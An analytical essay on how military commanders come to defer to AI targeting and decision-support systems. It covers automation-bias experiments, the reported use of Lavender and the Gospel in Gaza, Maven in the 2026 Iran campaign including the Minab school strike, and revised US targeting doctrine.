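Raz also held that an authority's judgement should replace the decider's own, not be added to it. To see why, suppose the software is right 90 times in 100 about whether an object is a launcher, and the analyst is right 80 times. If she overrules the software whenever they disagree, her final answers are still her own, and she is right 80 times. She can improve on that only by accepting the software's answer in at least some disagreements. To do better than the software, she has to know something about when it fails, for instance that timber lorries have been using this wood all morning.

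Someone who defers to an authority can still reject its clear mistakes, which Raz distinguished from great ones. A person adding up thirty numbers may be wrong by thousands, and nobody will notice without redoing the sum. A tiny error may be obvious at a glance, for example if the total is a whole number but exactly one of the thirty numbers has a decimal fraction. Similarly, an officer who looks briefly at a recommended target can catch clear mistakes, such as coordinates in the sea, but not a plausible case of mistaken identity, which she could find only by redoing much of the work.

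Raz accepted that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Many opponents of autonomous weapons believe that killing is one of these matters. If they are right, no level of accuracy would justify deferring to a machine.

In other tasks, humans have very strong reason to defer to the machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots are to "attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring closely. Kahn argues from this example that putting a human in the loop can give a false sense of security.

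She is right about the aircraft, but a catapult launch is an unusually favourable case because the task hardly varies, everyone agrees on what success is, and the result is visible within seconds. Deciding whether a particular man belongs to an armed group has none of these advantages, and an army may never find out that it was wrong.

### Formal authority and cognitive authority, together and apart

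A machine can have either kind of authority without the other. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | People adopt its judgement | People do not adopt its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Its output formally settles the question** | The F/A-18's computer flies the launch and the pilots trust it | A circling weapon chooses its own target under orders from division, but the brigade commander doubts its target recognition |
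| **A human formally decides** | An officer approves whatever the targeting software recommends | The crew of the USS *Vincennes* reject their combat system's identification |

A commander who doubts a weapon she has to use can still limit the damage, perhaps by sending it only where there are no civilian vehicles, but her doubts don't affect what it hits once it is there.

Keeping both kinds of authority with humans is not automatically safer. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

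Cognitive authority without formal authority is the hardest combination to detect, because an approval after careful thought and an approval by habit leave the same entry in the log. The difference is in how the officer would have responded to a different recommendation. If the officer would also have approved a timber lorry had the software listed one, the software's judgement decided the matter.

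Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, objects to treating the human and the machine as separate deciders. She argues that decisions emerge from their interaction, which she calls "distributed agency", and that a human at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. Most real cases probably fall between the cells of the table. An analyst might accept the software's identification of a vehicle but dispute its location. It therefore makes sense to apply the distinction to one question at a time. The distinction is still worth keeping because an investigator needs to know whose mistake put the lorry on the list.

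### How deference grows without an order

Suppose the brigade acquires software that sorts incoming reports. On a busy day 400 arrive and the intelligence section can read 40, so the software selects the 40. Analysts can catch a report that should not have been selected because they see it, but they have no similar chance to notice one that was left out. Psychologists call it an error of omission when people fail to act because the system did not alert them.

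A filter can also leave out people. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined an Israeli system that used data from mobile-phone towers to estimate how many civilians remained in parts of Gaza. Israel had cut the power lines, Gaza's only power station had stopped, and the telephone network was badly damaged, so many residents could not have charged or used a phone. The estimate alone would not show a commander that anyone was missing. The organisation warned that commanders might wrongly conclude that an area held few or no civilians.

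The software then ranks what it has kept. Staff start at the top and stop when they run out of time. They are free to look at the thirty-fifth item, but on most days nobody does.

The system then frames the decision. The screen might describe the object as "launcher, 91 per cent" and offer a choice between artillery and a drone, but not the option of continuing to watch the wood, which the staff would once have considered. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that people who lose control over the set of choices lose control over the reasoning itself, often without noticing. That is too strong as a general rule, because an experienced officer can ask for an option that is not on the screen. But asking takes time and confidence, and she is less likely to have either when the next target is waiting.

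*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, describes a human who keeps the right to decide but has less and less time to reflect, and so becomes a supervisor rather than a decision-maker. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly received recommendations from the Maven software in minutes. Superiors who see recommendations arrive that quickly may come to expect approvals in minutes as well.

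By this stage the staff may no longer be able to check the machine's judgement. A second source is useful only if it could show that the first is wrong. If the analyst confirms the launcher by looking at the same drone footage, processed by the same software, her agreement adds almost no evidence. The brigade may also have moved the people who used to compare sources by hand to other work, because the software seemed to make them unnecessary.

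Finally, the staff lose practice. In a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation removes the routine work that keeps people skilled, yet leaves them to take over in the hardest situations. Evidence of this among military analysts is thin. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reported a dispute among senior Israeli officers over whether the focus on AI had weakened the military's intelligence capabilities, and Ynet reported similar concerns about human intelligence work. The dispute suggests that people close to the work noticed something, but only tests of the same analysts before and after they started using AI could measure a loss of skill.

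A good record speeds up the process. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review of earlier experiments, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. As a machine improves, its users become less prepared for its remaining mistakes, though they may still make fewer mistakes overall. Annett and Giordano call the cognitive effects of this drift "measurable" but give no measurements, so their account is better read as a plausible mechanism than as a finding.

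### Experiments on automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. In 2003 it contributed to two accidents in which American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement when there is good reason to think the machine is more reliable, as in the case of the *Vincennes*.

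In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications, with either ten or seven seconds for each. Except in some control rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came at random from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and was either right or wrong. The instructions described its source as either extensively tested and trained or still in training.

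Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after advice. The estimated probability of switching to the AI's answer rose from 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI (an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience) to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Self-confidence also mattered. People who had got every practice round wrong switched to the AI's answer over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

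The curve measures reliance, not bias, because it counts switches to correct and wrong recommendations alike. The differences are also modest. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by arguing that military personnel had no reason to perform such a task differently. Their later study with Samotin casts doubt on that. In May 2025 the three gave the same test to 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by eye, and only when the AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

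| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and trust in it. Cadets made the dangerous error less than half as often as the public, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public). But cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. The first and last rows together imply that roughly half of the contradictory advice was wrong. If so, both groups must have rejected most of the correct advice.

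It is less clear that this should be called "aversion". Because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, it was no more accurate than guessing between the two possible answers. By Raz's test, nobody gained anything by deferring to it, although participants who had been told about "extensive testing" could not have known that. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from ordinary confidence in a first answer.

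The study gives some evidence against the idea that soldiers will simply follow a machine's advice, but it doesn't show that training made the difference. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. The experiment couldn't detect errors of omission. It also put the cadets under none of the pressure of a wartime headquarters, since they spent twelve minutes identifying aircraft for a little course credit. According to research that Bode cites, people defer to machines more under such pressure.

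Cadets changed their answers at almost the same rate for the AI as for the human analyst, 6.5 against 6.1 per cent. They responded more to how the adviser was described, switching in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it had not. Comparable members of the public reacted about equally to both descriptions.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

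The most disputed real case involves two Israeli programs, Lavender and the Gospel. Lavender, which the military developed in 2020, estimated how likely a person was to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to The Jerusalem Post, a person's score could reportedly rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. Lavender's results fed into the Gospel, a broader system that analysts could query and that also suggested targets such as rocket launchers.

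For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that the AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources said that their colleagues treated the output "as if it were a human decision".

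The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* draws on accounts from the same six officers. One said they handled dozens of targets a day and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that the work was easier because the machine "did it coldly".

The sources also said the military knew that about one in ten of the people Lavender marked had been marked in error. According to Ynet, the military approved wide use of the program after checking a random sample and finding it 90 per cent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly included. A quick check that a target is male catches only the most obvious of these mistakes.

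OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the Gospel and other programs identified around 200 targets during the 2021 fighting. An American research group later found that the AI had plenty of examples of targets but lacked data on things that analysts had examined and rejected. A program trained on few rejected cases has little basis for learning what should rule a target out. When the military ran short of targets in the later war, the Gospel could quickly generate hundreds more, according to a Washington Post report that NZ Herald reprinted. A much-repeated comparison is 50 targets a year in the past against 100 in a single day. Common Dreams attributed it to an unnamed source in one article and to Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, in another.

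The Israeli military (IDF) denied the central claims in its reply to the Guardian. It said it used no AI that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also publicly defended using the software to collect and analyse information.

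The military's and the officers' accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), which compares the accounts, notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The accounts do conflict over whether Lavender predicted membership and whether the army required a real check.

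The officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, notes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Outsiders do not know how many people on the list the military attacked, how typical the 20 seconds were, or what other checks came before or after. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin consider the reports of approval within seconds "likely incorrect". They cite the Washington Post investigation and argue that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. But that investigation probably did not settle the matter, since The Jerusalem Post's summary of it mentions a debate within the military over whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny.

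RUSI's commentary suggests that hurried reviews came from a mixture of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. If the officers' account is accurate, automation bias explains only part of it, because they apparently knew the error rate and were following a policy that let them skip the checks. In that case, the army had formally transferred the decision about whether a man was a militant to the program, rather than just drifting into deference. Humans still decided whether to strike, and they had also set the score threshold for the list. A lower threshold adds more people on weaker evidence.

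At twenty seconds per name, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Half an hour per name would take 18,500 hours, which a hundred analysts could finish in under five weeks, so time alone did not force such short reviews. Half an hour may not be enough to establish whether someone belongs to an armed group, but it allows a search for contrary evidence. Opinio Juris accepts that such lists could be a useful start if enough analysts checked every entry.

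On the published evidence, deferring to Lavender would fail Raz's test. Nobody has reported how often analysts working without it were wrong, so we don't know whether it judges membership better than they did. The officers also had reasons to consider that went well beyond membership. According to Abraham, the army usually attacked these men at home at night, with their families present, and a membership score gives no information about who else is in the house.

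### Commanders have always relied on staff

None of this is arguably new. A brigade commander has never inspected every photograph. She relies on an analyst to filter and rank the reports and recommend what to do, and on a busy night she may approve the recommendation in less than 20 seconds. Wilson's concept describes trust in an analyst as well as trust in software, and the cadets at West Point deferred to a human adviser about as often as to an AI. RUSI's commentary says a commander must understand the logic and evidence behind a recommendation, whether it comes from an analyst or a model.

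The reply is right that relying on other people's judgement is normal and that a quick approval is not always careless. If three people have already questioned the evidence, a commander can reasonably sign in seconds. The time she spends is therefore a poor measure of control unless we also know what happened before the file reached her. The officers' account of Lavender is troubling mainly because they say people did very little checking before a target reached the person approving it.

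One difference between software and a human staff is scale. A staff can produce only so many targets, which limited how many a commander had to judge. Software removes that limit, but the commander has no more time to judge targets than before. An army can restore the balance by hiring reviewers or accepting fewer targets, so scale depends on policy as much as on technology.

Opacity is a weaker objection than it first appears. The brigade's lawyer can question an analyst about the evidence, and a good analyst may admit that she doesn't know. Bode lists the inability to say "I don't know" as a typical trait of machines. But a score of 55 out of 100 does indicate doubt, and human experts are often bad at explaining their own intuitions. Engineers can also test a program on thousands of past cases to see where it fails, which would be impractical with an analyst. Still, the commander can't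 question a particular score in the minutes she has unless the software also shows her the evidence behind it.

The most important difference is that every user of a program shares its errors. Suppose two analysts each mistake one civilian in ten for a militant. If their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same civilian only one time in a hundred, so a second opinion removes most of the mistakes, but it removes none if both rely on the same program. Human analysts also share training, informants and pressure from above, so their errors are not fully independent and a second analyst helps less than this. But a program that flags frequent changes of phone number as suspicious will do so for every person in Gaza and every officer who consults it, at a time when bombing is forcing people to move house and replace lost phones.

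Engineers can correct a shared error for everybody at once, but they have to learn about it first. RUSI's commentary found no indication that the Israeli military was feeding the results of its strikes back into its models, and cited +972's claim that the army had stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants. Without those assessments, nobody would learn which of the men it had killed were on the list by mistake.

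## Command-and-control concepts that give decisions to machines

Lavender supplied Israeli analysts with people's names. Military planners in the United States and China want software to do much more of a headquarters' work, such as matching weapons to targets, drafting orders and starting some tasks without waiting for an officer. Their concepts overlap and their titles are not very informative, so the table sorts the concepts by the decision each would transfer from humans to machines.

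| Concept | Decision that moves | Who makes it without the concept | Who or what makes it under the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised control, decentralised execution | Where scarce aircraft go | Ground commanders, each for their own sector | One air commander, perhaps with planning software |
| Mission command for machines | How to carry out a task | The machine's operator | The machine, within bounds |
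| Mosaic warfare | Which units fight together and what each does | Staff officers | A control program, whose proposals a commander accepts or rejects |
| CJADC2 | Which weapon answers which sensor's report | The service that owns the weapon | Whoever runs a shared network, partly through software |
| "Intelligentized" warfare | What the situation is and how to respond | Chinese commanders and their staffs | Command software under human supervision |
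| US targeting doctrine of 2026 | When to start a step in the targeting process | A human operator | AI, while a human monitors |

### Centralised control and decentralised execution

Air forces moved decisions between people long before they could give decisions to software. In North Africa in 1942 and 1943, American ground commanders kept aircraft for their own sectors, so the Allies could not concentrate air power where it mattered most. American air doctrine has since given one air commander control of the aircraft in a theatre of war, while squadrons and crews decide how to fly each mission.

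The air commander's staff produce a daily order that tells units what to fly, when and against what. Planning each order takes 72 hours, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Staff develop and nominate targets, choose weapons, allocate aircraft, and then write and distribute the order. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose decision-support software that would shorten this cycle. Officers would still approve the order, so the software would gain no formal authority, but everyone who reviewed the plan would start from the software's allocation.

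They found that the data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the data the software would need sits in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats.

If planning took six hours, the air commander could revise the plan several times a day, but she would also have to judge each revision. In 2021 the US Air Force changed its formula for command and control to "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution", partly because an enemy could destroy or cut off a single control centre. If a smaller headquarters suddenly has to allocate aircraft with a fraction of the usual staff, it will have a strong reason to rely on software.

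### Mission command for machines

Massie (2016), a Royal Air Force pilot on exchange at US Air Force headquarters, proposed in *Autonomy and the Future Force* that commanders extend mission command to machines. The choice of method would pass from the operator to the machine. Like a human subordinate, the machine would work within bounds set by the commander and would have to report and ask for guidance when it came close to one.

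The wider a machine's bounds, the more autonomy it has. A remotely piloted Reaper drone has none in this scheme, because it only responds to its pilot's inputs. Aircraft software that balances fuel between tanks has some, though a human takes over when something unusual happens. A firewall that blocks computer viruses without human approval has a great deal.

Massie would set a machine's bounds according to how predictable the result is. He sorts tasks from repetitive to unique, depending on how much the surroundings and the required result change. Where an enemy reacts and the surroundings keep changing, people cannot be sure what a machine will achieve, so they trust it less and supervise it closely, which he calls "control". Where the task repeats, they can "command" the machine by giving it a range of activities and then monitoring it. He compares this to a flying instructor who gives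 a novice direct orders and relaxes as the student gains experience.

Massie would give machines the most freedom in the most predictable conditions, which nearly reverses the reason armies adopted mission command for people. Armies adopted it because fighting is unpredictable and a captain at the front often understands it better than headquarters does. Massie acknowledges this tension. He notes that 15 years of operations against insurgents taught commanders to trust junior leaders in complex conditions, and he expects commanders to gradually loosen their restrictions on machines too.

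A captain can depart from an order's instruction to serve its aim. If her orders are to destroy a launcher so that a convoy can pass, she may leave it alone once the convoy has turned back. A circling weapon that has only a description of the launcher will attack anyway. Language models have narrowed this gap since 2016, because a program can now take a written aim as input and plan from it. The commander would still need to know before the battle whether the program will follow the aim when the wording of the order conflicts with it.

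In one of his examples, a Patriot air-defence battery could have authority to detect, judge and engage anything in a "cleared free-fire area". Much depends on the bounds being right. In the 2003 accidents, friendly aircraft were flying where Patriots could engage them. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that Admiral Bradley, who oversees US special operations forces, set a similar condition for a future in which AI determines targets. He said people must be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

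### Mosaic warfare

Mosaic warfare would use software to help decide how a force is put together. The idea came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Harrison Schramm developed it in *Mosaic Warfare* (2020), a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. A destroyer or a fighter carries its own sensors, weapons and means of command. *Mosaic Warfare* proposes spreading these functions over a larger number of smaller, cheaper units, many without crews, and combining them differently for each task. An opponent would then struggle to work out what it was facing. Clark, Patt and Schramm call this "decision-centric" warfare because it targets the opponent's ability to make decisions more than its ships and aircraft.

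Staff officers could not recombine such a force by hand in the time available. Even with only 40 drones and 25 targets, there are about 6 × 10³⁵ ways to assign a different drone to each target. The CSBA report therefore proposes "human command and machine control". The commander describes the task and its limits. The control program identifies the available units it can communicate with and recommends combinations of them. The commander accepts or rejects a recommendation, and the program passes tasks to the units. Because she can command only the forces she can communicate with, enemy jamming may change who commands which units during a battle.

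CSBA tested the concept in a series of wargames that compared teams using a traditional US force with teams using a mosaic force. The designers wanted to know whether players would trust the control system, and whether it would help them act faster, do more things at once and confuse the opponent. They concluded that players were willing to work with the system's proposals, and that the mosaic force could carry out more actions at once, in combinations that were harder to predict.

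These results show that the division of labour makes sense to experienced players, but they are weaker evidence that it would work in war. No control system of this kind existed, so the games had to simulate one, and it could make only the mistakes the games' designers gave it. The players also faced no real jamming or false reports, and nobody died if they accepted a bad proposal. Patt had worked on the idea at DARPA, so the games were not a test by sceptics.

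The phrase "human command" can also obscure how much decision authority has moved to the program, because a commander who picks one of three proposals has not seen the billions of combinations the program left out.

### Linking sensors to weapons

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the US plan for connecting its forces. "Combined" means with allies, "joint" means across the armed services, and "all-domain" covers land, sea, air, space and computer networks. The plan aims to let any sensor pass a target to any suitable weapon. For example, an Air Force drone might find the launcher under the trees when a Navy ship has the best shot. Using another service's weapon normally requires asking that service. CJADC2 would give the choice of weapon to whoever runs the shared network, and partly to the software that proposes which weapon to use against which target.

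CJADC2 covers many programmes. The Pentagon announced a first basic version in February 2024, but in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the department still lacked a proper framework for guiding the work and measuring progress. In a later memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg put the Maven Smart System near the centre of CJADC2. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes his plan to make Maven a "program of record", which would give it stable funding.

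### From sensor feed to strike in the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone footage with image recognition. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds, now combines that with maps, messages, planning tools and language models. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use it as their model of what military decision-support software does. In the case of the brigade's launcher, the process would run roughly like this:

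1. The system takes in drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports, weather, and the positions and supplies of friendly units. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites a count of more than 179 data feeds by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven.
2. Image recognition marks a possible launcher on a digital map. Other software connects the mark with the patrol's report. Language models can help to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.
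3. An intelligence officer examines the evidence and decides whether to nominate the object as a target.
4. The system gives the target a priority and suggests which friendly units are best able to attack it.
5. The commander, or whoever holds her authority, approves or rejects the strike after the usual legal and damage checks.
6. The software writes the target message in the right format and sends it to the firing unit's own system, so nobody has to retype the coordinates.

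People hold formal authority at steps 3 and 5. The software's judgement has the most influence at step 2, where it affects what the officer looks at, and step 4, where it affects which options the commander thinks she has. Although step 6 looks like clerical work, retyping the coordinates also gave somebody a chance to notice that they fell inside the village.

The best-known figures come from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that can command several divisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that its first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, "did not go especially well", but that by 2022, 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), an earlier CSET study by Probasco, describes the corps' goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour to accept or dismiss a target. Even if all 20 people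 did nothing else, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each decision.

The ratio of 100 to 1 calls for some caution. Military computing also improved in many other ways between 2003 and 2022, and the count presumably leaves out the engineers and data specialists who keep the system running. The ratio measures labour and does not show whether the targets were good ones. Much of what 2,000 people do is repetitive, but they also check one another's work, and the ratio does not separate the two.

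Maven's published accuracy figures are poor, though they are old. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing the system correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Air Force Times traces similar figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. It also quotes a Ukrainian source saying that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. Newer models may do much better, but the Pentagon has not published figures to show it.

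Maven still spread, reaching 20,000 active users by 2025. By early 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or a global function) had licences. GZERO Media reports Manson's estimate that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards.

### Delta, built from the front line upward

Ukraine's Delta began with volunteers and spread to the defence ministry, unlike Maven, which began as a Pentagon project and spread to large headquarters. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether Ukraine already had working CJADC2 technology. It did in one respect, because units using different drones and sensors could see one another's reports.

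Delta mainly moves information, much of it laterally between units. A drone crew can learn from Delta that a neighbouring unit saw a vehicle ten minutes ago, while the crew's own commander still decides whether to attack. In an American corps using Maven, the report is more likely to go up to a targeting cell, which then sends a task back down. The difference is due partly to the software and partly to the weapons. A small drone with a range of several kilometres affects few people outside its sector, whereas a corps' long-range missiles are scarce and may pass through airspace that others are using.

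The system also lets Kyiv influence the front without giving orders. Ukrainian units earn points for hits they can confirm on video and exchange the points for drones and other equipment. Officials set the number of points for each type of target. If they raise the reward for killing drone operators, crews have more reason to hunt them, but each crew still has the authority to choose its own targets.

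### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military theorists describe warfare as passing from a mechanised stage to an "informatized" one, which depends on networks and data, and then to an "intelligentized" one, which depends on AI. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In intelligentized warfare, software would take over much of the work of understanding a battle and planning the response, which Boyd called orientation.

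Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) examined Chinese military writing on the subject. The title refers to the point at which some People's Liberation Army (PLA) thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human thought. Commanders would then have to leave more decisions to machines and supervise them without controlling each action. The US Defense Department's 2022 report on Chinese military power described a more definite concept, "multi-domain precision warfare". Under it, the PLA would use big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's network of forces and then combine its own services to strike them.

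The PLA has its own reason to want such software. For years, its newspapers have complained about the "five incapables", meaning some officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. An army that doubts its junior officers may prefer to give decisions to a program that headquarters has approved. But PLA commanders share authority with political officers who represent the Communist Party, and the party may be unwilling to let any person or machine make decisions without supervision.

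These writings do not describe current Chinese forces. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), another CSET study, reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles and found that experts worried about data, networks, testing and whether commanders could trust AI. The PLA has also not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody knows how its officers would behave if a program's advice conflicted with their own view.

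### Operation Epic Fury

The largest known test of an AI-supported command system began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The American campaign was called Operation Epic Fury. Admiral Brad Cooper, who headed Central Command, wrote on 11 March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but that AI tools could cut processes that took hours or days to seconds.

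O'Connor (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets had been hit within 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. The Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a sworn declaration for a lawsuit, quoted by Just Security, that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

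Sources differ on what the AI did to produce these numbers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Anthropic's model Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Formally, a point of interest becomes a target only when a person nominates it. How much this difference mattered depends on how often officers rejected what the software showed them, and the Pentagon has not released that figure.

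The first day's total is also a poor measure of how fast AI can find targets, because military planners prepare the opening strikes of a war in advance. At least one of these targets came from intelligence that was years old. After the first day, the average fell to roughly 400 a day. If Manson's estimate of 5,000 a day is right, Maven could process about twelve times as many targets as the coalition was hitting, so something else, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions, was probably limiting the campaign. These figures don't show whether the strikes brought the United States closer to its aims.

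### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that a Bloomberg investigation found more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 182, according to the American television station KEYT.

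The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so its findings are known only through officials who spoke to reporters. Military intelligence had listed the site as part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report on the American coverage, says that the site had changed and that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

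Investigators reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts, and excessive reliance on AI. The last refers to people in Central Command who expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in files on possible targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

The headline "Pentagon Blames AI" therefore overstates the reported findings, which do not include a claim that software chose the school or mistook it for a barracks. A false entry was already in the database, and some staff relied on Maven to catch such entries. They seem to have made an error of omission by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that the file was current, when the system may never have been built to give one. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International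 Humanitarian Law* (2026) had warned two months earlier about uncritical reliance on platforms that present the output of several models through one "smart" interface.

Earlier accounts fit this reading. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human mistake in war. An official later told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers. AI could still have made the mistake harder to catch. Just Security mentions a more troubling report that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If they did, better software would not have been enough, because the commanders had already been warned.

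American forces made similar mistakes before they had Maven. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the director of the CIA told Congress that databases still had the embassy at its old address. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan and a 2021 drone strike there that killed ten civilians. Crootof is right that the institution is responsible for the accuracy of its own files. But a headquarters that strikes 1,000 targets a day uses many more of those files than one that strikes 100, and has less time to discover which are wrong.

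### The revised US targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026, two months after the strike on Minab. It did not publish the text, so only the 2018 edition is public. Bloomberg disclosed the revision on 25 June. Most importantly, the new doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a phrase that *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) quotes from the coverage. The doctrine presents these systems as an evolution from present ones, which have a human in the loop.

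Wondrasek, writing for a software company's blog, concludes that the phrase ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. The quoted words do not establish that. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, summarises the Bloomberg report more cautiously, saying that AI could start certain steps in the process under a human's supervision. In the brigade's case, an AI system could "initiate" any of the following:

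- sending a drone to look at the wood again after a weak signal
- opening a file on the suspected launcher and asking for a second source
- drafting an order to fire and placing it before the commander
- sending that order to the battery unless she stops it in time

Only the last would transfer the decision to strike. The others would still matter because whoever starts a task also affects what people spend their time on. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the tools the department uses now, while the phrase in the doctrine seems to concern systems it expects to have.

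According to Wondrasek, the text also says that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". The second warning closely resembles what investigators reportedly found at Minab, but a representative of the Joint Staff, the senior military staff in Washington, told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years.

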